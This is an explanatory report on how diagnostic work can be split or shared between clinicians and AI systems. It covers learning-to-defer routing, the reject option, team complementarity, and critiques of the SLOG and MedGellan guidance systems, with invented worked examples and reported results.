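# Separation of responsibilities in medical decisions shared by clinicians and AI

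## Routing a medical decision and sharing it

Separation of responsibilities assigns each case to one agent, human or machine, who decides it alone. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, find that most methods that pair an expert with a machine-learning model follow this principle, and they argue that it is suboptimal and potentially unsafe in high-stakes work such as diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give nearly the opposite advice, based on an experiment with professional radiologists. They conclude that unless someone can correct the mistakes radiologists make when using machine predictions, the best design gives each case either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance.

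A hospital could decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia in three ways. It could let a program label the image and act on the label without a doctor looking. It could have a radiologist read the image without a program. Or the radiologist could read it after seeing a program's output about the same image, which makes the reading an assisted decision. That output might be a label, a probability, or guidance, which describes the evidence or presents arguments about it without stating a final decision. A decision is also assisted when the program proposes a label and the doctor accepts or overrules it, which *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight.

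Separation of responsibilities rules out assisted decisions, so either the program or the radiologist must assess each image alone. Choosing between them for each image is called routing.

### The predictor and the deferral rule

Banerjee and colleagues describe routing with two functions of an input x, here the digital image. The predictor f(x) returns an answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The deferral rule d(x) returns either "machine" or "human", which splits all possible cases into a machine set and a human set with no overlap. When a new X-ray arrives, d runs first. If the image falls in the machine set, the output of f becomes the decision. If it falls in the human set, the machine defers, and the radiologist reads the image without any help from f.

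The rule uses only x, while the radiologist may know more. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore writes the human's answer as a function of x and further information z, which the machine never receives. In a hospital, z might be the patient's history or the result of an extra test.

The older way to build d is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. It depends only on the program's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own best answer. The usual model sets a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount c, between 0 and 1, for declining to answer. If the program is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the program keeps the images on which its confidence exceeds 80 per cent and passes on the rest. Applied Radiology's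 *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a breast-screening version in which the program's confident results stand and two radiologists read every mammogram on which it is uncertain.

Punzi and colleagues separate low-confidence cases into ambiguous and novel ones. An ambiguous case lies close to the boundary between two answers, such as a faint shadow that might or might not be pneumonia. A novel case looks unlike anything in the training data, such as a child's X-ray given to a program trained on adults. Novel cases are harder to handle because the program may assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Banerjee and colleagues note that the reject option works well provided that the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the program is right on about 70 per cent of the images to which it assigns 70 per cent confidence.

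Even a perfectly calibrated program's confidence does not reflect how accurate the doctor would be on the same case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness very well, the program should defer to the doctor even when it is fairly confident. They propose a method called learning to defer, which trains a system to route cases so that the human and machine together make as few errors as possible.

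### The system loss

The quantity to minimise is the system loss, the total cost of everything that the pair gets wrong plus the cost of asking the human. In the notation of Madras and colleagues the individual terms are log-probabilities with a minus sign in front. It is easier to read as a sum of costs, which is how Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, set it out:

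L = Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + sᵢ · γ ]

The sum runs over the cases i. The switch sᵢ is 0 when d assigns the case to the machine and 1 when d defers it to the clinician. The true answer is yᵢ, the clinician's answer is hᵢ, and ℓ is the loss for an answer given the truth, in the simplest version 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The first term adds the machine's loss on the cases it keeps, the second adds the clinician's loss on the deferred cases, and the third adds a constant γ for each deferred case to account for the clinician's time.

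Learning to defer differs from the reject option only in the middle term. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every case. The reject option is therefore the right method for a doctor who performs equally well on every case, but presumably all doctors do better on some cases than on others.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, whose motivating examples include chest X-ray triage, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the optimal rule for deferring to an expert when every error has a loss of 1 and deferral itself adds none. The rule is to defer whenever the expert's probability of being right, given the input x, is at least as high as that of the machine's best answer. If deferral adds a loss of γ, the expert's probability must be higher by at least γ.

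Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. A program has to estimate them from past cases that carry the image, the true answer and a clinician's answer. One approach works in stages: train the predictor as usual, train another model to predict where the clinician goes wrong, and send each case to whichever has the lower estimated chance of error. The alternative is to train predictor and deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag do this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. Their training loss for a single case is

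−log p(y | x) − 1[h = y] · log p(defer | x)

where 1[h = y] equals 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always pushes up the probability of the true diagnosis, and it pushes up the probability of deferral only on cases that the expert got right. They prove that minimising this smooth function over all possible models recovers the best rule described above. The original count of errors jumps between 0 and 1 and is very hard to minimise directly.

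Training the predictor and the routing rule together can help because the predictor doesn't have to be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case with two groups of patients, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the predictor can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. A predictor trained alone has to use one line for both groups, which will probably fit neither well. If the rule leaves the larger group to the expert, the predictor can fit the smaller one well.

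Leitão and colleagues point out that this specialisation makes the predictor useless on the cases it is likely to defer, so its output cannot help the human with them either. A hospital that trains for routing in this way cannot use that model to assist radiologists with the images it sends them, or to read those images when radiologists are away. Learning to defer also needs a human answer for every training case. Once routing is running, radiologists do not read the images in the machine set, and the images they do read are not a random sample, so it is difficult to update the rule from the hospital's own records. The rule also routes each case separately, regardless of how many radiologists are on duty.

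The experiments in these two founding papers did not closely reproduce radiologists' working conditions. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real records of human decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray test.

### A thousand X-rays

An example with invented figures shows where the gain from routing comes from. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 700 are easy and 300 are hard. On the easy ones the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the clinician 91 per cent. On the hard ones the machine is right 70 per cent of the time and the clinician 75 per cent.

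| Who decides | Right on 700 easy | Right on 300 hard | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 665 | 210 | 875 |
| Clinician alone | 637 | 225 | 862 |
| Routing (easy to machine, hard to clinician) | 665 | 225 | 890 |

Routing beats the machine by 15 X-rays, and all 15 are hard ones. It beats the clinician by 28, all of them easy.

Each deferral adds a loss γ, which can cancel this advantage. The machine alone has a loss of 125 errors, while routing has a loss of 110 + 300γ because the clinician reads 300 images. Routing is therefore better only while γ is below 0.05, meaning that one reading by a clinician adds less than a twentieth of the loss from a wrong diagnosis. This threshold equals the difference between the clinician's 75 per cent accuracy on those images and the machine's 70 per cent.

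With these numbers, a reject option does as well as learning to defer, because the clinician is stronger on the images where the machine is weak. If the clinician were right on only 65 per cent of the hard images, a reject option with its threshold at 80 per cent would still send all 300 to the clinician, because the machine has not changed. The total would fall to 860 correct answers, which is worse than the machine alone. Learning to defer would keep every image with the machine and stay at 875.

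The table's figures also depend on d sorting easy images from hard ones without error. If it missorts a tenth of each group, and the missorted images are otherwise typical, the total drops from 890 to about 886, and roughly a quarter of the advantage over the machine disappears. Even with perfect sorting, 110 X-rays are still read incorrectly. Of these, 75 are hard images that the clinician read unaided, and part of Banerjee and colleagues' objection is about these cases.

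### Dividing by case, by task and by order

Routing divides work by case, but work can also be divided within a case, and much of the argument over "separate roles" in radiology concerns division within a case. Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol use the broader term role separation for giving AI and radiologists distinct tasks or distinct cases. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the three models in their editorial. In the AI-first model, the AI handles an early part of the work, such as preparing the clinical context from the patient's health record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist begins and the AI does complementary jobs such as drafting the report. In the case allocation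 model, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist, and the rest to both.

Only case allocation resembles separation of responsibilities, and only in part, because its combined stream consists of shared decisions. The doctor-first model separates roles, but the radiologist still makes every diagnosis. The AI-first model is even closer to what Banerjee and colleagues recommend, because a program that summarises the record before the radiologist reads the image gives guidance on that case. Evidence for either of these models is therefore not evidence for routing, and objections to routing should not be treated as objections to role separation as a whole.

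When the radiologist and the machine both read the same image, the radiologist may see the machine's answer before forming a view or only after committing to one. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging*, a literature review, treats the choice of order as controversial. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) cites earlier experiments, outside radiology, in favour of forming an independent opinion before receiving advice. In one phase of the design that Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024) describe in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, the person decides first, the machine computes its own answer separately, and it objects only if the two answers differ and its record on such answers is good enough. "AI first" can mean that the program prepares the file, or that its diagnosis is on the screen before the radiologist has looked at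 the image. These are likely to affect the radiologist's judgement quite differently.

### Biases and team performance

Anchoring is the tendency to hold on to an initial impression and leave other possibilities unexplored. Automation bias is following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have prevailed, as when a radiologist drops a correct suspicion of pneumonia because the program returned "normal". Automation neglect is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct alert from a program with an excellent record. Both sides of the dispute appeal to such biases, but Banerjee and colleagues stress over-reliance, while Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

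Complementarity means that the team does better on average across cases than either agent alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the standard test: the team's loss must be strictly lower than the smaller of the two individual losses. The team in the invented X-ray example passes, with 110 errors against 125 and 138 for the two agents working alone. Synergy means that both agents contribute to the same case and reach a better decision together than either would alone. The X-ray example shows no synergy, because the two agents never examined the same image. Under routing, the answer is always either the machine's or the clinician's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that an exchange between the two could end in a diagnosis that neither had proposed at first.

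Routing cases between a clinician and an AI can outperform either alone as long as each is better on some cases and the routing rule can identify those cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a different condition for assisted decisions. In its mathematical model, an assisted human can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the human. The range of AI ability in which this holds narrows as the human and the AI share more of the same information.

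Sources use "complementarity" and "synergy" differently. Banerjee and colleagues also apply the terms to equally good decisions made with less cognitive effort. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves "synergy" for a combined system that outperforms both of its members, which this report calls complementarity. Topol remarks in the RSNA release that several recent studies of generative AI have not demonstrated the expected synergy between AI and physicians, and he could be using the word in either sense.

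## The argument that splitting the decision is suboptimal

In the hypothetical example, routing gets 110 X-rays wrong even with perfect sorting. The machine misreads 35 that no clinician looks at, and the clinician misreads 75 without seeing anything the machine computed about them. The argument against separating responsibilities is that both a clinician and a machine were available for all of these X-rays, but the system used only one of them for each.

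Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, first raised this as an objection to learning to defer. They called the setup "suboptimal and potentially dangerous" because people may over-trust the machine's decisions and get no help with the hard cases it defers to them. In the workshop version of the paper, they introduced the name "separation of responsibilities" and changed "dangerous" to "unsafe". There, they argued that the separation is suboptimal because the clinician gets no help with the deferred cases, and unsafe because a clinician who anchors on the machine's decisions no longer oversees them, although governments increasingly require such oversight. Their remedy, learning to guide, trains the machine to describe what matters in the image and leaves every decision to the clinician.

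The 2024 paper keeps this wording, and two later papers restate the objection. *Medgellan* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) states that one of the two agents "always remains un-assisted". *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) makes the milder claim that routing leaves limited room for the two agents to work on the same case.

### Complementarity, synergy and reliability

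In 2024 Banerjee and colleagues set out three criteria for a human-machine team in high-stakes work. Complementarity concerns decisions on average, synergy concerns individual decisions, and reliability means that the team's decisions are more reliable than either member's.

Those who argue that splitting the decision is suboptimal accept that routing can achieve complementarity, because it saves the clinician effort and can raise average accuracy. They cite a proof that learning to defer can do this under suitable conditions. They don't extend this claim to synergy, because the clinician and the AI never both contribute to the decision on the same image.

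They argue that splitting the decision also makes it less reliable, because clinicians get no help with some cases and rely too much on the AI for others. They don't measure reliability, which makes this criterion the hardest to assess. They remark that interpretable guidance helps a clinician judge the guidance, and therefore how reliable the decision is. This suggests that reliability partly means being able to tell a sound decision from a doubtful one. On that reading, routing does have a weakness, because each image gets only one opinion and there is never a disagreement to show that a decision may be doubtful.

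### A case that no routing rule can solve

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the claim about wasted information. It constructs a task on which every routing rule is right only half the time, even though the human and the machine together have all the information they need.

Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions. The machine receives one two-valued feature, such as a summary of the vital signs, which narrows the four conditions to two. The clinician has another, such as an item from the patient's spoken history, which narrows them to a different pair. Each guesses at random between the two remaining conditions and is right half the time. The rule that routes each patient to the machine or the clinician uses only the machine's feature, so accuracy stays at 50 per cent whichever it picks. Even a hypothetical rule that always picked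 a correct guess when there was one would reach only 75 per cent, because both guesses are wrong for a quarter of patients. Anyone with both features could identify the condition every time, because only one condition fits both.

Real cases are less extreme, but clinicians do have information that programs lack. Pugnana and colleagues mention acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where a physician may consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants. The standard score for such patients uses nine variables, and anticoagulant use is not one of them.

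The example supports only part of what Banerjee and colleagues want. Pugnana and colleagues build on the example with a design in which the clinician supplies the missing information and a second model makes the decision. The advantage over routing comes from combining both features, and the example leaves open whether a person or a program should do this.

### What advice is worth to an ideal clinician

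There is a more general reason to think that an unaided clinician is at a disadvantage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of a signal, v(S), as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from it, compared with deciding on no information. If H is what the clinician knows and A is the machine's output, the output adds

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

to what the clinician has already. This quantity is never negative. An ideal decision-maker who receives useless output can ignore it and choose exactly as before, so the worst that extra information can do is nothing. Routing withholds A on every deferred case and so gives up whatever v(A | H) would have been.

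The machine's output can add more value to the clinician's findings than it has alone. The same paper describes a very rare disease that doctors treat only above some threshold of probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient in 1,000 has the disease, that treatment requires a probability above 50 per cent, and that the clinician's findings and the machine's output each multiply the odds by 50. Either one alone raises the probability to about 5 per cent, which is too low for treatment. If the two draw on separate evidence, together they raise it to about 71 per cent. No routing rule could lead to treatment here, because neither the clinician nor the machine has enough evidence alone.

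Because real clinicians are not ideal, the framework subtracts a behavioural penalty, the extra loss from using the output badly. Advice does harm exactly when this penalty is larger than v(A | H).

The 300 hard X-rays can illustrate how large the two terms can be. Suppose the clinician feels sure about 180 of them and is right on 85 per cent of those, and feels unsure about the other 120 and is right on 60 per cent. The clinician then gets 153 plus 72 right, the same 225 as before. The machine is right on 70 per cent of each group, its errors are independent of the clinician's, and the only possible answers are pneumonia and no pneumonia.

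| How the clinician uses the machine's answer | Right on 180 sure | Right on 120 unsure | Right on all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see it, or ignores it | 153 | 72 | 225 |
| Follows it only when unsure (ideal use) | 153 | 84 | 237 |
| Always follows it | 126 | 84 | 210 |

A hospital that kept its routing rule but showed the clinician the machine's answer on deferred images could raise its total from 890 to 902, if the clinician used the answer ideally. The answer also has some value when it doesn't change the clinician's decision, because it gives information about reliability. If an unsure clinician learns that the machine agrees, the chance that their shared answer is right rises from 60 to about 78 per cent.

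The gain of 12 correct answers disappears if the clinician also gives way often enough when sure. Following the machine on all 180 of those images loses 27 correct answers, so following it on a randomly chosen 12/27 of them, about 44 per cent or 80 images, cancels the gain. The two disagree on only roughly 65 of the 180, so the clinician breaks even by giving way in about 29 of those disagreements.

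The 44 per cent assumes a clinician who takes the advice every time it would help. One who follows the machine on only half of the unsure images gains 6, and the advice then does net harm if the clinician also gives way on more than about 22 per cent of the sure ones. A clinician who ignores the machine altogether forgoes the 12 but still scores 225, losing nothing compared with routing. One who always follows it drops to 210, so over-use is more dangerous here than under-use.

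The argument depends on the machine being more accurate than the clinician on some of the deferred cases. If both were 60 per cent accurate on the images the clinician is unsure about, the machine's label would add nothing there, and any yielding to it on the images the clinician is sure about would only lower accuracy. This is a real possibility, since a routing rule tends to defer the cases on which the machine is weak. A description of the image from the machine might still help even if its label did not, by ruling out some conditions or pointing to a feature the clinician had missed.

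People may also treat a recommendation as independent evidence when it rests partly on evidence they have already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* studies this error, called correlation neglect. For example, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow may count it twice when a program flags pneumonia because of the same shadow. In the paper's model, when the overlap in evidence is moderate, a weak AI makes people who make this error perform worse than they would alone, and the best policy is to withhold its output until it improves. When the overlap is high, assistance is never the best arrangement. A radiologist and a program looking at the same image probably rely on much of the same evidence, so the theorem about ideal decision-makers doesn't establish whether radiologists should see the program's output.

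Researchers can at least estimate from past cases how much sharing a case between a clinician and an AI could improve decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value that a signal adds beyond the decisions an agent already makes. If an AI's predictions add a large value beyond clinicians' decisions, they contain useful information that those decisions do not reflect. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also measures the reverse, the value that human decisions add beyond the AI's predictions. Both calculations assume a perfectly rational user, so they give an upper limit on the benefit of sharing a case. They also need both the clinician's and the AI's answers on the same cases, which a hospital stops collecting once it sends each image to only one of them.

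### The cases the machine keeps

Banerjee and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the problem with letting the machine decide. In their 2024 paper, they write that when the machine outputs a decision the human is "tempted to simply stick to it". In the MedGellan paper, they write that the human is "totally unaware of the system when the machine takes the decision". The two accounts cannot both hold for the same clinician and image, because nobody can anchor on an answer they have never seen.

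The later account fits their own definition of separation of responsibilities, under which no clinician reviews the images left to the machine. A clinician who could overrule the machine's answer would be making an assisted decision. Evidence that people anchor on machine answers therefore counts against assisted decisions, and only indirectly against routing. It even gives some support to routing, because a hospital could avoid anchoring by keeping the two agents apart.

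The failures also need different remedies. If clinicians see the machine's answers and approve them without thinking, the hospital can ask for an independent reading first, show the evidence without the verdict, or tell clinicians more accurately how often the machine is right. None of that helps if no clinician sees the case. The hospital could then have clinicians read a random sample of the images the machine decided alone, or narrow the set of cases it may decide. Sampling would also supply some of the human answers needed to retrain a routing rule, but it would catch most individual errors too late or not at all.

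The loss of oversight on unseen cases doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose a clinician checked all 700 easy images, with errors independent of the machine's. The clinician would be right on about 32 of the 35 images the machine got wrong, but would also disagree with the machine on about 60 images it got right. Overruling the machine in every disagreement would lower the number of correct answers from 665 to 637, so checking improves accuracy only if the clinician can tell which disagreements are worth pursuing. Accountability might still be a separate reason to have a person look at each image.

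The evidence for anchoring that Banerjee and colleagues cite can be interpreted differently. They rely on a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, which Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, examines in detail. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the first experiment, they then reversed some of the AI's predictions, so that its real accuracy in the test was 58 per cent. Participants often followed the wrong predictions, but did so less when they had more time.

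Collins objects that trusting a source one has good reason to think 85 per cent accurate is not a bias, even if it leads to errors. He also points out that in the second experiment, every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall performance hardly changed. He seems right that "bias" is the wrong word, but the distinction matters less to a patient, who suffers just as much whether the radiologist believed an inflated accuracy figure or stopped thinking. It does affect what a hospital should do, since a misinformed radiologist needs a better figure and one who has stopped thinking needs a different way of working.

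### Whether guidance prevents automation bias "by construction"

In the 2023 preprint, Banerjee and colleagues write that responsibilities "cannot be shifted" under learning to guide, because by design the human makes every decision. In the workshop version and again in 2024, they draw the stronger conclusion that this design prevents automation bias.

Having the clinician give the final answer doesn't by itself prevent automation bias, because the clinician can follow the machine's guidance too readily. In one sample from the 2024 paper, the guidance describes patchy opacities in the lung bases that "likely reflect areas of atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung. Atelectasis is one of the 14 conditions the clinician is supposed to diagnose, and a tired radiologist could copy that suggestion into the report as easily as a machine-generated label. Guidance can also mislead by omission,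 for example if it describes the heart and the lung bases but leaves out a fracture.

In MedGellan, the physician sees only the guidance, not the patient's record. The physician makes every decision but has almost no independent evidence for detecting mistakes in the guidance.

Other remarks by the same researchers presuppose that guidance can sway the person who formally decides. Banerjee and colleagues suggest filtering guidance by the model's own uncertainty "to prevent over-reliance", and they warn that someone could maliciously use the method to steer people towards an undisclosed third party's objective. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues explain that their newer system, ConfGuide, presents arguments for and against each flagged condition to minimise anchoring bias. They would have little reason to do this if leaving the decision to the clinician already prevented that bias.

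A weaker claim, that guidance without a verdict may reduce over-reliance, is plausible. Such guidance gives the clinician nothing to accept with a single click, and the clinician can check a statement about a particular part of the lung against the image. However, the reported experiments used simulated clinicians, so they do not show whether real clinicians would rely on the AI less.

### The demand on the clinician's attention

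Banerjee and colleagues concede that learning to guide is "more cognitively demanding" than routing. This is awkward for them because their definitions of both complementarity and synergy include saving mental effort. In the X-ray example, the clinician would read all 1,000 images with accompanying text under learning to guide, but only 300 images, without text, under routing.

Guidance must improve accuracy enough to justify the extra reading. Suppose it brings the clinician to the ideal 237 on the hard images but doesn't help with the easy ones, where the clinician still gets 637 right. The total is then 874, below the 890 from routing and just below the 875 from the machine alone. To match routing, the guided clinician must get at least 653 easy images right, which would close more than half of the clinician's gap to the machine on those images.

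If guidance closes the whole gap, the total is 902 correct answers and 98 wrong ones. The system loss adds γ for each reading by the clinician, so the loss is 98 + 1,000γ for the guided arrangement and 110 + 300γ for routing. The guided arrangement has the lower loss only if a reading adds less than about 1.7% of the loss from a wrong diagnosis (γ below about 0.017). This comparison doesn't include the time it takes to read the guidance.

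Banerjee and colleagues justify the extra effort by arguing that routing is unsafe for any high-stakes work, not by a calculation of this kind. They say that few errors are acceptable in such work and that a person must stay in charge throughout, as legal frameworks increasingly prescribe. If that requirement is accepted, γ is irrelevant, because the machine may never decide alone, however much time that would save. But someone who cares only about the number of correct diagnoses has no reason to accept the requirement in advance.

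Later work by Banerjee and colleagues tries to reduce this burden. They observe that earlier guidance combined information about every possible outcome and could be hard to take in, so ConfGuide gives arguments only about the conditions a program has flagged. The clinician has less to read, but in their evaluation the decision-maker cannot review conditions the program has marked as absent, which leaves those decisions to the program alone.

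## Guidance systems in which the machine informs and the clinician decides

Learning to guide was meant to address the problems Banerjee and colleagues see in routing, and they have built three systems on it: SLOG in 2024, MedGellan in 2025 and ConfGuide in 2026. SLOG trains a report-writing program on the quality of the decisions that follow from its reports. MedGellan uses a general-purpose language model to summarise the patient's file. ConfGuide narrows down the possible findings, then gives arguments for and against each one that remains. Almost all the results come from experiments in which a model stood in for the doctor, so they are weak evidence of how real doctors would perform.

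### SLOG: training on the quality of decisions

SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide) starts with a program that already writes radiology reports from chest X-rays. The program learns by imitating radiologists' text, so training can penalize an error about a feeding tube as heavily as one about a collapsed lung. Banerjee and colleagues want reports that are accurate about whatever matters for the diagnosis, even if lesser details are less accurate. Training for that directly would require a doctor to make diagnoses from thousands of draft reports. SLOG replaces the doctor with a second model, the surrogate, which takes an image and a draft and estimates whether the resulting diagnoses would be right.

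For chest X-rays the procedure has four steps:

1. The generator learns from 125,417 real reports to write the findings section, which describes what is visible in the image.
2. It drafts findings for a tenth of the training images. A simulated clinician takes each image with its draft and marks 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture or "no finding", as present, absent or unclear.
3. A comparison with the reference answers shows which labels the simulated clinician got right, and the surrogate learns to predict this.
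4. The surrogate then stays fixed while the generator trains for ten more rounds, with the surrogate's score as part of its objective.

The reference answers are diagnoses that an automatic tool extracts from the radiologist's written impression. An answer therefore counts as right when it matches what the tool extracted from one radiologist's report.

In step 4 the generator G minimises

CE(G) − λ · averageₓ [ (1/14) · Σₖ qₖ(x, G(x)) ]

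The cross-entropy CE(G) measures how far the generator's text departs from real reports, and including it in the loss keeps the generator from losing its ability to write them. The score qₖ(x, G(x)) is the surrogate's estimate of how good the decision on label k would be, given image x and the generated text. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a lower loss. The weight λ balances the two aims, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, the natural baseline. The images in the second term need no labels, so the generator can train on many more images than doctors could rate.

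To judge the decisions, Banerjee and colleagues use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported findings that are really there, and recall is the share of real findings that someone reports. With TP for true findings reported, FP for false alarms and FN for missed findings,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 ignores correct "absent" answers. Most of the 14 labels are absent in most patients, so if those answers counted, a clinician who always answered "absent" would seem to do well. Micro F1 is calculated from all the labels pooled together, so common findings dominate it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label such as fracture counts as much as a common one such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

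The March 2026 revision of the SLOG paper applies the method to three report generators. The figures compare ordinary fine-tuning with SLOG, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Generator | Surrogate's score | Micro F1 of simulated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 0.39 → 0.44 | 32.55 → 33.91 |
| R2GenCMN | 1.85 → 2.02 | 31.34 → 32.04 |
| R2GenMamba | 2.11 → 2.12 | 30.97 → 32.90 |

The surrogate learns from ratings between 0 and 1, but some of its average scores are above 1, so the scores are probably log-odds, the usual raw output of such a model. If so, the predicted chance of getting a label right with R2GenCMN rose from about 86 to about 88 per cent. This looks far better than a micro F1 of 32, partly because the surrogate's score includes correct "absent" answers, which F1 leaves out.

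SLOG improves decisions with all three generators, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. But among these three, the larger the rise in the surrogate's score, the smaller the improvement in decisions. Three generators are too few to establish a pattern, but the surrogate's score is still a poor indicator of how much a hospital would gain.

It is also unclear how much the surrogate matters. Banerjee and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train it. With R2GenCMN, a surrogate trained on 1 per cent of the examples gave a micro F1 of 31.89, and one trained on 10 per cent gave 32.04. The researchers conclude that a little feedback is enough, but another possible explanation is that a better surrogate doesn't improve the guidance much.

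The first surrogate, in the 2023 workshop paper, was a simpler model, a ridge regression. Banerjee and colleagues reported a typical error of 0.1828 on 1,627 test cases and called this well within the variance of the human judgements, 0.1817. But this kind of error should be compared with a standard deviation, which has different units from a variance. If 0.1817 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.43 and the surrogate predicted well. If 0.1817 is instead a standard deviation, the surrogate did no better than guessing the average every time.

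Absolute performance on X-rays is low. Even with SLOG, about two thirds of the findings the simulated clinician reported were wrong, and it missed about two thirds of the real ones. With R2Gen, the simulated clinician caught roughly one pneumonia in 150 and no fractures. SLOG did much better on an artificial task, in which the text described coloured shapes and a program applied six yes-or-no rules to the description. Micro F1 rose from 95.05 to 97.12 on that task, but an accurate description there already contains the whole answer, which is seldom true of a radiology report.

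### One pulmonologist and 55 X-rays

The 2026 revision also includes a test with a real doctor, a pulmonologist (lung specialist) with three years of clinical experience. The doctor worked through reports on 55 X-ray studies from two versions of R2GenCMN, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with SLOG. The reports came in mixed order with no sign of which version had written them. Banerjee and colleagues give the counts for each label, which add up as follows:

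| | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings reported | 36 | 46 |
| Real findings missed | 64 | 54 |
| False alarms | 108 | 143 |
| Micro F1 | 29.51 | 31.83 |

With SLOG's reports, the doctor identified ten more real findings and raised 35 more false alarms. Recall rose from 36 to 46 per cent, while precision fell from 25.0 to 24.3 per cent. F1 improved, but wrong labels rose from 172 to 197 out of 770. SLOG's reports therefore made the decisions worse if every error counts equally, as in the simplest form of the system loss, and better only if a missed finding counts more than 3.5 times as much as a false alarm.

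Banerjee and colleagues observe that medicine often treats over-detection as the less risky error. That is reasonable for a collapsed lung, but a false alarm can lead to another scan or a worried patient, and most of that harm falls on healthy people. The correct label was "no finding" for nine of the 55 studies. The doctor gave that label to four of the nine when using the ordinary reports and to one when using SLOG's.

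The test used only one doctor and 55 studies, so its results are very uncertain. For pleural effusion, F1 fell from about 65 to 53, but the 95 per cent intervals run from 40 to 82 and from 31 to 72. The doctor had a machine-written report in both arms, so the test compares two kinds of guidance and cannot show whether either is better than reading the X-ray without guidance. The main simulated results have the same limitation.

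### MedGellan: a summary in place of the file

In MedGellan, Banerjee and colleagues avoid training a model by using an existing one, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, to write the guidance. The aim is to use two earlier documents to predict the diagnoses recorded at discharge. The documents are the triage note, with the vital signs and complaints recorded when the patient arrived in the emergency department, and the report on a chest X-ray. The dataset has 1,366 hospital admissions.

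The assistant processes information in the order a hospital would receive it. It makes an initial assessment from the triage note, revises it using the radiology report, and writes a summary that rates the main concerns as high, moderate or low in likelihood. Banerjee and colleagues call this "Bayesian-inspired", after the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, although the model doesn't calculate probabilities.

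The assistant's instructions forbid it to give a final diagnosis but also call for the most probable clinical concerns, with "high likelihood of X" as a sample phrase. A summary containing "high likelihood of pneumonia" is guidance only in a narrow sense, because a reader could turn it into a diagnosis by deleting "high likelihood of".

A simulated clinician then reads the summary and assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues score the codes at two levels: the broad chapter, such as diseases of the respiratory system, and the narrower category, such as a type of pneumonia. Four language models take the clinician's part. The figures below are for chapters and compare a simulated clinician that reads both original documents with one that reads only the summary:

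| Simulated clinician | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.26 → 0.30 |

With the summary, the simulated clinicians listed more diagnoses, but many of the additions were wrong. Recall rose for all four and precision fell for three, though F1 rose in every case. For every 100 correct chapters, Llama 3 70B found about 13 more and also gave about 11 more wrong ones. Recall was much lower at the category level, where even the best simulated clinician found only 17 per cent of the correct categories with the summary, against 12 per cent with the original documents.

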